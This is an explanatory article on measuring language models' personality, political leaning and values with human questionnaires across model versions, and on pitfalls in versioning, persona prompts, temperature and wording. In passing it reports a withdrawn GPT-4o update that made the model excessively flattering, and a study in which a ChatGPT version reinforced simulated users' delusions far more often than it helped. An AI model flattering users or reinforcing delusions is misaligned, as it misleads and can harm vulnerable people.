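# Personality, Political and Value Questionnaires Given to Successive Generations of Language Models

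## What the questionnaires measure, and what counts as a model generation

Psychologists have spent about a century writing questionnaires that score people's character, values or politics. Large language models are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that produce text one word or word fragment at a time. Once these programs could hold a fluent conversation, researchers began giving them the same questionnaires, and repeating this whenever a new model came out. *AI Psychometrics*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, makes the usual case for doing so, which is that models, "metaphorically speaking", pick up traits from the human writing in their training data, that these traits may affect what the models produce, and that questionnaires are an easy way to detect them.

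In February 2025, several outlets reported that ChatGPT was moving to the right, though Forbes posed this as a question in *Is ChatGPT Turning Right-Wing?* (Mihov, 2025). In *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*, Desmarais wrote for Euronews that Chinese researchers had seen the shift in ChatGPT's answers to the Political Compass Test, an online quiz, although the answers still fell on the libertarian left. The reports differ on what the researchers compared. According to Desmarais, they gave the quiz to each model more than 3,000 times to see how its answers changed. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT’s Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds*, they compared newer versions of two models with older ones. A change within one model and a difference between successive models are separate claims that need separate evidence. Checking the headline requires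 knowing which model answered, on what date, and how much its score varies when nothing has changed. Even with that information, it remains unclear whether the score measures a political leaning at all.

### How a model is made

A language model calculates, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next token is (a token is a word or a piece of one). Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, write this as

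P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ)

Here xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ is all the text before it, f is the neural network and θ is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. When a researcher submits a questionnaire item, the text so far contains the item and the instructions, and the next token may be "4". Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 0.7 and "5" a probability of 0.3. One run records either a 4 or a 5, and a thousand runs average about 4.3. A setting called temperature widens or narrows this distribution. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most likely token, so it records a 4 every time.

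Developers set the weights in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on example answers and on people's ratings of its output, so that it follows instructions and answers in a recognisable manner. The default persona, the character the model adopts when no prompt assigns another, comes largely from this phase. Most questionnaire studies test post-trained models because those are the ones the public uses.

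The system prompt is text that a developer or operator places before the user's message. It is part of the context x₍<ₜ₎, not the weights θ, so a developer can change how a model comes across without any training. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company did this on 22 January 2026, when a new system prompt made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

The weights of a released model do not change while people chat with it. User feedback can change them only when the developer trains again, and releasing the result creates a new version. Learning from users therefore cannot explain drift within a single version, although Desmarais and Gizmodo both repeat the researchers' suggestion that ChatGPT may move for this reason.

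### Families, generations and versions

A model family is one developer's line of models, such as GPT or Claude. A generation is a major step within the line, as from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A version is a single fixed release. One generation often contains several models of different sizes. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists three GPT-5.6 models released in July 2026: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper middle option; and Luna, for high-volume work. Comparing the large model of one generation with the small model of the next mixes the effect of generation with the effect of size.

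Whether a model name identifies one fixed version depends on the developer's conventions. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to never changing the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. From the Claude 4.6 generation on, IDs such as claude-sonnet-4-6 contain no date but still refer to one fixed snapshot. For some earlier models, Anthropic also accepts a short alias that points to the newest dated snapshot, so the version it refers to can change. Even when the weights are fixed, Anthropic warns that changes to the systems around the model (the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic) occasionally cause small differences in behaviour under an unchanged ID.

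Alongside its named models, OpenAI offers an identifier called chat-latest, which points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. In 2026 OpenAI pointed it at new snapshots on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, so a questionnaire score recorded under "chat-latest" means little unless the test date is also given.

Product names identify a model even less precisely. OpenAI's release notes list eight changes to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between August 2024 and May 2025, all under the same name. One of them, on 25 April 2025, made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update four days later. Agreeableness scores collected that weekend therefore describe a version that is no longer available.

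Differences between versions of the same model can be large. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. GPT-4 also answered opinion-survey questions less often in June than in March, so a June average would be based on a different set of answered questions than a March average.

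*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, from outside the questionnaire literature. The researchers tested how ChatGPT responds to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas over 20-turn conversations, and compared their results from early October 2025 with an earlier run from mid-August. Both runs used the API, the channel through which programs send requests to a model, and the same identifier, gpt-5-chat-latest. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing the delusion, as helpful ones. In October the ratio was reversed. GPT-4o barely changed across the same two runs, so a change in the test itself is an unlikely explanation. The probable cause is an update to GPT-5 Instant, listed in OpenAI's notes for 3 October 2025 and meant to improve how it handled distressed users,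 though outsiders cannot confirm this. The study also found that nominally the same model behaved differently through the API and in the ChatGPT window.

Old versions also become unavailable. In *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, Fujimoto and Takemoto (2023) found that a March 2023 snapshot was much closer to the political centre than David Rozado had earlier found the January version to be. They wanted to check the January version themselves, but by mid-May they could no longer access it.

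### The instruments

An instrument is a questionnaire, and an item is one of its questions or statements. Researchers profile language models with a short list of instruments that psychologists, political scientists or website owners wrote for people.

| Instrument | Items | Answer scale | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) | 44 | 1–5, agreement | Five traits |
| IPIP-NEO | 300, or 120 in a short form | 1–5, accuracy as a self-description | Five traits and 30 narrower facets |
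| Short Dark Triad (SD3) | 27 | 1–5, agreement | Three traits |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-30) | 30, plus 2 attention checks | 0–5, relevance or agreement | Five foundations |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) | 40 | 1–6, likeness to oneself | Ten values |
| Political Compass Test | 62 | Four options, no midpoint | Two axes, each from −10 to +10 |

The Big Five are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the standard dimensions of personality psychology. The BFI-44 measures them with short phrases that complete "I see myself as someone who...". The IPIP-NEO takes its items from a public-domain pool and splits each trait into six facets, such as anxiety and anger for neuroticism. The SD3 measures the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism (a manipulative, calculating outlook), narcissism and psychopathy, with nine items for each.

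Moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgements draw on separate concerns, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one half of the MFQ-30, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to deciding whether something is right or wrong, and in the other they agree or disagree with moral statements. Each foundation's score is the mean of six items. A 2023 revision, the MFQ-2, splits fairness into equality and proportionality and uses a scale from 1 to 5, so scores from the two editions are not directly comparable.

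The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as power and universalism, on opposite sides. Each PVQ item briefly describes a person and what matters to them, and respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves. Some respondents rate nearly every portrait as similar, so Schwartz recommends subtracting each respondent's mean over all 40 items. A model that averages 4.8 overall, 5.5 on benevolence and 3.5 on power has centred scores of +0.7 on benevolence and −1.3 on power. Centred scores show priorities among values, and a researcher who compares one model's raw scores with another's centred scores will find spurious changes.

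The Political Compass Test comes from a website rather than a laboratory. According to *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), its 62 statements cover six thematic areas and yield scores on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, with negative numbers meaning left and libertarian. The test forces a choice by offering no neutral option. This format appeals to researchers who need millions of answers, since essays on the same topics would take far more computing, but it may distort the result. Fujimoto and Takemoto gave seven political tests to one ChatGPT snapshot. On a test with a neutral option, the snapshot scored almost centrist, at 2.8% right-wing and 11.1% liberal. On the Political Compass Test, it scored 30.0% left and 48.2% libertarian, and they suspected that the missing midpoint explained much of the gap.

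### Scoring, on four items

Nearly all these scores are averages. The complication is that many personality inventories mix forward-keyed items, where agreement raises the trait score, with reverse-keyed items, where agreement lowers it. Before averaging, the researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers by subtracting each from the sum of the scale's two endpoints. On a 1–5 scale that means 6 minus the answer. Here is a made-up scale for extraversion:

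| Item | Keying | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks easily with strangers | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Stays quiet in company | reverse | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Livens up a dull meeting | forward | 5 | 5 |
| Avoids being the centre of attention | reverse | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

The score is (4 + 4 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 4.5, which indicates strong extraversion. A researcher who forgot to flip the reverse-keyed items would get 3.0, the midpoint of the scale, from the same answers. Reverse-keyed items also partly protect against response bias, the tendency to lean towards one end of the scale whatever the item. A respondent who ticks 4 throughout gets 4, 2, 4 and 2 after the flip, which averages 3.0. If all four items were forward-keyed, the same respondent would score 4.0 and appear extraverted.

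### Reliability, validity and the human comparison

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its users claim it does. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy every morning is reliable but not valid. Ye and colleagues list several kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well a test fits the theory behind it, such as the Big Five, and predictive validity is how well its scores predict something else, such as performance at work.

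The classic way to check a test's reliability in people is to give the same group the same test twice, some weeks apart, and correlate the results. For personality inventories the correlation is usually high, and researchers usually infer that the test measures a trait, an enduring tendency, rather than a passing state. The inference is persuasive because people sleep badly, quarrel, get good news and forget their earlier answers in those weeks, yet still score about as extraverted as before.

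Claims about a model's stable character usually assume, without saying so, that consistent answers on a retest are evidence of a stable trait, as they are in people. But a model's fixed weights don't change between tests, and under greedy decoding the same prompt should produce the same answers each time because of that setting. A better check is to vary things that shouldn't affect the answers. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that a model's score shifted with the phrasing of the prompt and after fine-tuning (a further round of training on a chosen set of texts), and that politically rich texts moved it no differently from neutral ones. They argue that people do not behave like this. That is too generous to people where phrasing is concerned, since survey researchers have known for decades that wording affects human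 answers. The fine-tuning result is harder to dismiss, because nobody expects a voter to change position after reading neutral text.

The comparison is even weaker when a new generation replaces the model, because the new generation is a different network that the same company has trained on other data towards partly similar aims. Giving it the old questionnaire is more like testing the next person to hold a job than retesting the same employee. If the scores match, the developer has reproduced something about the old model, on purpose or not.

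A difference between versions counts as a change only if it exceeds the difference between two runs of one version. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls the check on this a null test: draw two independent samples from the same unchanged model and confirm that the measured difference is zero, within noise. If repeated runs of an old version score between 4.0 and 4.3 on agreeableness, a score of 4.2 for a new version shows no detectable change. Kaplan complains that most studies of drift skip this step. He studies judged behaviour rather than questionnaires because he holds that drift cannot be found by asking the model, since the weights that may have changed also produce its description of itself. This objection applies to personality inventories, which rely on self-description. Human inventories share the weakness to some extent,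 but a person filling one in can draw on years of their own conduct.

Anyone comparing successive models therefore has to ask which scores changed between releases, and whether the scores are any evidence of the models' character, meaning how they behave outside questionnaires. Answering one question does not answer the other. For example, a score could stay at 4.2 for five generations only because the models tend to choose "agree".

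## Deciding which respondent to test: version, system prompt and persona

People fill in a questionnaire as themselves, but a language model can answer as any character the tester describes, so the tester has to choose a character as well as a model version. Putting "You are a shy accountant" before the questionnaire item "I am the life of the party" changes the probabilities of the five possible answers, even though the model's weights stay the same. The same weights can therefore produce different profiles for different characters, and a claim about "the model's profile" is incomplete without the character that answered.

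In practice, testers choose among three respondents:

| Respondent | What the tester sends | What the score describes | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare API | Items and answer instructions, no system prompt | The default persona of one version | A new version |
| Product | The same items, typed into the public app | A version together with the developer's system prompt and the user's settings | A new version, a new system prompt or a changed setting |
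| Assigned persona | A description of a character, then the items | How one version plays that character | A new version or a reworded description |

The choice of respondent should depend on the claim being tested. Someone checking a headline such as "the new ChatGPT has moved right" should test ChatGPT itself, because the headline is about the product and Kirgis and colleagues found that nominally the same model behaved differently there and through the API. The tester should use a fresh account, because some products store a user's traits and preferences and adapt their answers to them. A researcher who wants to know what a new round of training did should use the bare API for both versions. A company that plans to deploy a model with its own system prompt, which may include instructions about political topics, learns most by testing the model with that prompt.

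### How far a prompt moves Big Five scores

The third respondent is the most variable. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues measured how variable it is in the preprint *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which they later extended to models as recent as GPT-4o. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, which differed in size and in whether they were instruction-tuned.

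The first stage tested whether the scores were coherent. The team used the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. Each item came with one of 50 short biographies (one mentions a blog about saltwater aquariums and a peanut allergy), one of five wordings of the instruction and one of five versions of the answer scale. That makes 1,250 combinations and, over 419 items, 523,750 answers per model. Each prompt contained only one item. Earlier attempts had given a model whole questionnaires at once, so that each answer built on the previous ones, according to St John's College, Cambridge, in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*. The team recorded the option to which the model gave the highest probability, rather than letting it write an answer. This makes the result reproducible but, as the team concedes, differs from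 the way people normally use a model.

Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, approaches 1 when the items for one trait rise and fall together. For Flan-PaLM 62B, an instruction-tuned model, the reliability figures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. For PaLM 62B, a base model of the same size, alpha lay between −0.55 and 0.67 depending on the trait. Scores on the two inventories should also correlate with each other. In the base versions of Llama 2 the correlation was about zero. In the chat versions it was 0.59 for the 7-billion-parameter model and around 0.8 for the two larger ones, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. The variation in all these scores comes from the biographies and wordings that the team supplied, so a high alpha means that a biography which raises one extraversion item raises the others too. This shows that the model plays characters coherently, but doesn't show that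 it has one character of its own.

In the second stage, the team tried to set the models' scores. They used 104 adjectives that mark the high or low end of a Big Five trait, such as "talkative" and "silent", and added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to create nine target levels per trait. When they targeted one trait at a time, the requested level and the resulting IPIP-NEO score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 in eleven of the twelve models tested.

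A high rank correlation only means that the scores moved in the right order. How far they moved depended heavily on model size. On a 1–5 scale, the median scores under the lowest-level and highest-level prompts can differ by at most 4.00. The difference was 3.67 for Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest model, and at least 3.00 for GPT-4o. Three small models struggled to reach 2.00, and Mistral 7B Instruct moved by only 0.78. Scores on traits that the prompt did not mention mostly stayed the same, though conscientiousness and neuroticism shifted somewhat.

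Setting all five traits at once was harder for every model than setting one. When the prompt specified only agreeableness, Flan-PaLM 8B's median score was 2.37 at the extremely low setting and 4.12 at the extremely high one. When the prompt also specified the other four traits, the medians were 2.88 and 3.52. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still shifted each trait by 2.5 points or more on average.

The team also had the largest model in each family write social media posts under the same prompts. The posts reflected the requested levels too, although short posts are a narrow sample of behaviour. A more important limitation here is that only models with reliable scores went on to the second stage, and no base model qualified. The study therefore shows that instruction tuning makes scores more reliable and valid, and that the range grows with size among instruction-tuned models, but not whether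 instruction tuning itself widens or narrows the range.

### Whether the range grows with size or with generation

The study provides little evidence about generations. It rated GPT-3.5 Turbo poor to neutral for shaping and GPT-4o excellent, but OpenAI has published neither model's size, so the effect of generation can't be separated from that of size. Political tests provide more evidence. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 synthetic personas, and measured what share of the two-axis space the answers covered. Coverage grew with size, from 35% for Llama 3.1 8B to 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 14% to 37% between the small and large Qwen2.5 models. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer version of the same size, covered 46%, slightly less than Llama 3.1 70B.

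The researchers then added an explicit label to each persona. The label "right-authoritarian" moved the three models of 70 billion parameters or more about 5 points to the right on the economic axis and about 7 points towards authority on the social axis. The four small models moved 1.4 to 4.5 points. "Left-libertarian" had smaller and less consistent effects, partly because the models already leaned that way, and three of the small models moved right economically. Large models were generally easier to steer, but the researchers warn against inferring a scaling law from so few models.

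Personas without any added label also shifted the scores. Those connected with business moved answers to the economic right, and those connected with history moved them left. Harmless-looking biographies added to create variation, as in the Big Five study, may therefore not be politically neutral.

A second study, *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025), comes closer to comparing generations. It looks for a language model's equivalent of the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society finds acceptable to express. Each model wrote a short essay on every Political Compass statement, first with no role and then in extreme ideological roles such as a right-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how far each essay agreed with its statement. In a check of 248 essays, its ratings matched those of human raters 90.3% of the time when only the direction counted. The positions reached in the extreme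 roles mark out the window, which the study reports as a percentage of the whole compass.

| Model | Default, economic axis | Default, social axis | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −2.0 | −1.2 | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.6 | −4.6 | 14.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −6.4 | −4.7 | 50.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −3.0 | −6.4 | 23.6% |
| GPT-4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 45.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.7 | −3.1 | 53.5% |
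| GPT-4o | −0.4 | −3.2 | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5% |
| Qwen 32B | −3.2 | −1.7 | 51.8% |
| Qwen 3 | −3.6 | −3.0 | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3% |

In the Llama and OpenAI families, each later model has a wider window. The default and the window also change separately. The economic default hardly moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, while the window grew by almost 12 percentage points. The default then moved 5.8 points to the left from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, while the window grew by less than 6 percentage points.

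The Llama series does not isolate the effect of generation, however, because its first step is from a 7-billion-parameter model to one ten times as large, and size alone widened the range in the persona study. Qwen and DeepSeek show the opposite trend. DeepSeek-R1, released after V2, stayed almost entirely within one small region near the centre of the compass. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi ran the models at temperature 0 (1.0 for GPT-5 mini) and give no estimate of run-to-run variation, so small differences between windows may be noise. Their table also lists identical default coordinates for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looks like a mistake, so the Claude defaults are better left out of any comparison.

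Some recent work finds that models are hard to steer away from their default behaviour. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that post-training pulls models towards a generic, educated, accommodating assistant, and that this default often persists when a user asks for something else. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that telling models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, to act as human participants in a learning experiment barely made their choices more human-like. That experiment measured behaviour in a task, and playing a character on a rating scale may be much easier than learning like one. A wide range of questionnaire scores across prompts could therefore overstate how much a prompt changes a model's other behaviour.

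Model size is thus better supported than model generation as a cause of a wide range. The evidence for generation is mixed, and improving it would require giving identical prompts to successive models of similar size from one developer.

### What a default profile describes

Suppose a new version scores 4.2 on agreeableness when tested through the API with no system prompt. The score could describe a disposition of the model, a property of one trained character or a setting of a product. What can be predicted from the score depends on which of these it describes.

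A disposition of the model would be a tendency that comes from its weights and appears in every character it plays. The best evidence for one would be a lean that survives many different personas. In the persona study, all seven models' answers stayed mostly in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass across 200,000 personas, and a second set of personas from another source gave the same result. However, an explicit label easily moved the larger models out of that quarter, which is evidence against a disposition. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* rejects outright the idea that models have dispositions. It argues that they show at most "personality expression", meaning regularities in their output that depend on training and context, because they lack the lasting inner states behind a human disposition. Ye and colleagues similarly contrast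 stable human traits with the easily steered traits of models.

Testers with access to a model's weights can look inside it. While a network processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A persona vector is the difference between two averages of these activations:

v = (mean over responses that show the trait) − (mean over responses that do not)

Adding a multiple α of the trait vector v to a model's activations as it writes pushes its responses towards the trait, without an instruction in the prompt. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, computed such vectors for 53 traits in two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored how strongly each response showed a trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering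 and gained at most 10 with it, steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10, and intractable if it started low and did not rise with steering.

All nine working-agent traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The models differed most on 19 general traits, which included the Big Five. In Qwen3-8B, 16 of these were steerable and three natural. In gpt-oss-20b, seven were steerable, seven natural and four intractable, and the procedure could not handle the remaining one. Zeng and colleagues suggest that post-training disposed gpt-oss more firmly toward some traits and against others. The two models come from different developers, so the result does not show that newer models resist steering more.

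The experiment is also weak evidence that a trait is "natural" to the model, because it only tried to raise scores, and a trait that already scores 95 cannot gain more than 5 points. To show that agreeableness is a disposition of the model, one would have to subtract the vector or assign a hostile persona and find that the score stayed high. The researchers also used gpt-oss-20b to judge its own responses, though on three traits its scores for a third model followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1 mini's.

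On the second reading, the profile describes the Assistant, the helpful character that post-training teaches a model to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, recorded the activations for each and found the main dimensions along which the roles differed. In all three models, the first dimension ran from roles like evaluator and consultant to roles like bard and ghost. The default persona lay only 3% of the full range from one end of this dimension, but well away from both ends of the other main dimensions.

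The researchers found nearly the same dimensions in the base version of Gemma. The axis is also relevant to Big Five scores. When they pushed base models towards the Assistant end of the axis and had them complete the phrase "I would describe myself as", the completions contained more words such as "friendly" and "kind". Gemma's contained fewer words for extraversion and neuroticism, and Llama's fewer for openness. Post-training therefore seems to select and develop a character from helpful human types learned in pretraining, and an agreeable default profile partly describes those types. The match with questionnaire scores is incomplete, since Ye and colleagues report that modern models score high on openness.

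Lu and colleagues also found that post-training ties models only loosely to this character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, and drifted away from it when the user disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message predicted a model's position on the axis well but the change from the previous turn poorly. Conversation placed before the test items can therefore change which persona answers them. Inventories that ask for self-description may cause a little of this drift themselves, though none of these studies checked.

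Assigning a persona can also fail without any outward sign. When researchers told Qwen 3 to be an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that it was a language model built by Alibaba. In such a case, the respondent is still the Assistant, even though the prompt calls it an economist. A tester can catch this by asking "Who are you?" after the persona prompt and before the first item.

A tester can also give each successive version several self-descriptions in turn as system prompts and, under each one, ask it to rate switching to each of the others. Ratings that stay the same whichever description the version currently has must come from training, whereas a consistent preference for the current description comes from the prompt.

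The third reading, that a score reflects a product setting, needs the simplest evidence. The score must change when the system prompt changes and the version does not. This reading is right whenever a developer adjusts the default personality through the system prompt, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Instant. Such a score does not support any inference about training.

For most questionnaire scores from the bare API, the evidence best fits the view that they describe the model's default persona. That default is consistent enough to measure, but in a large model a sentence or two of prompt can move a Big Five score by three of the four available points, which is hard to reconcile with a disposition of the weights as a whole. The strongest evidence for a more general disposition is the political lean that persisted across 200,000 personas.

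### Reporting the default together with the range

A score for one character cannot describe a model that plays many. Reports should therefore give the default score together with the lowest and highest scores that stated prompts can reach, and should print those prompts word for word. Take two invented versions of one model, tested for agreeableness on a 1–5 scale:

| | Prompted to be extremely disagreeable | Default | Prompted to be extremely agreeable | Range |
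|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Version B | 1.5 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

A report that gave only default scores would miss the difference between versions A and B. A firm that trains its sales staff against a simulated hostile customer would find version A too polite and version B suitable, while a developer worried about users turning its chatbot nasty would prefer version A. The report should give the lower and upper scores separately, because a default of 4.2 leaves only 0.8 points of room above it, and a single figure for the range would not show how much of the movement was above or below the default.

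The range of positions a model covers depends as much on the prompts as on the model. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of the political compass when it answered multiple-choice items as 200,000 mostly ordinary characters, and 15% when it wrote essays in extreme roles. The two studies also calculated their areas differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. Both versions in a comparison need identical prompts, preferably in several wordings, since a prompt that moved the old version may move the new one less only because the wording suits it less well. In the persona study, paraphrasing the instructions shifted the average position of even a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, by 0.45 points on the economic axis and 0.62 on the social axis. A difference of half a point between two versions' ranges, each measured with a single wording, is too small to report as a change.

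## Giving the questionnaire so that the scores can be repeated

Two large studies seem to disagree about whether a language model gives repeatable answers to a questionnaire. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave the BFI-44 and the SD3 to 25 open models with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters. From more than two million answers, they concluded that the scores are unstable even in the largest models. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven instruments to nine models in Chinese and English, five times each, and found the profiles repeatable enough to identify which model had answered. Differences in how the two teams gave their questionnaires probably explain most of the disagreement.

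### Recording what was tested

Before giving the first item, the tester should record the exact version identifier, the date, the full system prompt and the reasoning setting. The date is essential for aliases such as chat-latest. Shao and colleagues stored every raw answer with its model identifier, language, instrument, item number and run number, so anyone can trace a strange average back to the individual answers.

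Shao and colleagues tested one set of instructions from 10 to 17 April 2026 and an alternative set from 25 to 28 June. They acknowledge that any difference between the two could come from the instructions or from changes to the deployed models in between. Running both sets in the same week would have avoided the problem. Likewise, a tester comparing two versions of a model should question them side by side while both are available.

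The system prompt can change how much a model's answers vary as well as their average. Tosato and colleagues measured variability mainly by the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of a model's answers to one item across runs. Telling models to answer as a Buddhist monk or a teacher lowered it, and giving them a schizophrenia profile based on diagnostic criteria raised it. An antisocial profile changed the trait scores sharply but had no significant effect on variability, so only one of the two clinical profiles supports the study's general claim that "misaligned" personas are less consistent.

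Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some let the user choose how much. Tosato and colleagues tested the effect of this reasoning in several model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Answers varied more with reasoning on than off, and in OpenAI's gpt-oss models they varied more as the reasoning effort went up. The researchers think this happens because a model writes a different justification in each run, which leads it to a different answer. In the gpt-oss and Qwen 3 models, the probability of the chosen answer generally rose with reasoning, even as answers varied more between runs. Recording only that probability will therefore make a reasoning model look more consistent than it is. If the old version is tested with reasoning off and the new one with it on, the effect of the setting will look like a difference between generations.

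### Separate conversations or one sitting

People usually complete an inventory in one sitting. A model can do the same, but each answer it gives then becomes part of the text it uses to calculate the next. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of how psychologists use language models, points out that consistency within a conversation may only show that the model is continuing a coherent text. If the model happens to answer the first extraversion item with a 4, it may answer later ones to match, and the tester will take this for a coherent trait.

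The alternative is to send every item in a fresh conversation, as Shao and colleagues did. They gave each of the nine models 157 items in two languages and five runs, a total of 14,130 separate requests before retries. Item order cannot affect the answers because each request contains only one item.

Tosato and colleagues used reworded items to compare giving the whole questionnaire in one conversation with starting a fresh conversation for each item. Keeping the conversation history made answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. A small old model and a large new one could therefore differ in stability only because the tester used one long conversation. Fresh conversations are the better default for comparing versions. A tester who needs the whole inventory in one conversation, perhaps to imitate how a user would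 give it, should shuffle the items in each run, because otherwise every score includes the effect of one fixed order.

### Temperature and repeated runs

Temperature changes how much the answers vary, so the tester should set it explicitly and use the same value for both versions. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), repeated runs agree almost perfectly, but the model may be less consistent in ordinary use.

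Temperature 0 can also exaggerate a small change. Suppose an old version gives "4" a probability of 0.51 and "5" a probability of 0.49, and a new version reverses the two. At temperature 0 the recorded answer jumps a full point, from 4 to 5. At temperature 1 the average over many runs moves from 4.49 to 4.51. Averaging over a trait's items reduces such jumps, but does not remove them on a scale of only nine items. Reasoning models perform poorly at temperature 0, so Tosato and colleagues tested them at 0.6. Shao and colleagues left temperature at each provider's default, which is closer to ordinary use, but the defaults may differ between providers.

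When a model is sampled above temperature 0, the tester has to repeat each prompt and report the spread of the results along with the average, because the kind of null test Kaplan recommends requires the spread.

In *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023) made an early attempt to apply the test-retest standards of human psychology. They tested GPT-3 on 9 and 14 December 2022 and, for a later revision, six more models on 24 and 29 June 2024, using 21 scales that covered personality, self-presentation and political orientation. They calculated, item by item, how well each model's answers on the two days agreed.

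| Model | Scales with at least fair agreement, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 6 |
| Gemini | 5 |

These figures mostly measure run-to-run variation at the settings of whichever platform the researchers used, and they come from only two runs. The researchers report that no developer updated a model between the two test days, so the five-day gap should have had no more effect than a five-minute one. They also told the models to pretend to be human, so the answers are those of an assigned persona. Some of the low figures are artifacts, because agreement coefficients are unreliable when a model gives the same answer to every item of a scale.

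In their tables, GPT-4's average for conscientiousness was 3.67 on both days, but its answers to the twelve items behind that average agreed between the two days slightly less than chance would predict. A tester who kept only trait averages would call the model stable, so repeated runs also need comparing item by item.

### Varying the wording, order and labels

Repeating one prompt shows how much chance affects the answers, but not how much the prompt itself does. The tester therefore also has to vary the wording of the items and instructions, the order of any items that share a conversation, and the order and labels of the answer options, none of which should make a difference. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown. A tester who uses only one format may report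 a preference that the labels produced. Reversing the answer scale also exposes response bias, and rewording the items makes it less likely that a model is reciting a published item it recognises.

In their central experiment, Tosato and colleagues gave each model the items in 250 random orders, at temperature 0 and with the conversation history kept. Larger models gave steadier answers, but the standard deviation stayed above 0.3 points on the five-point scale even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. Larger models also scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism and the dark traits, often outside the usual human range. The researchers note that these extreme scores may explain some of the steadiness, because answers near the end of a scale have little room to vary.

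The standard deviation of 0.3 is for answers to single items. If the errors on nine items were independent, the standard deviation of their average would be 0.3/√9 = 0.1. If a given order pushes all nine errors in the same direction, averaging does not cancel them. A tester should therefore measure the spread of trait scores directly instead of estimating it from the item figure.

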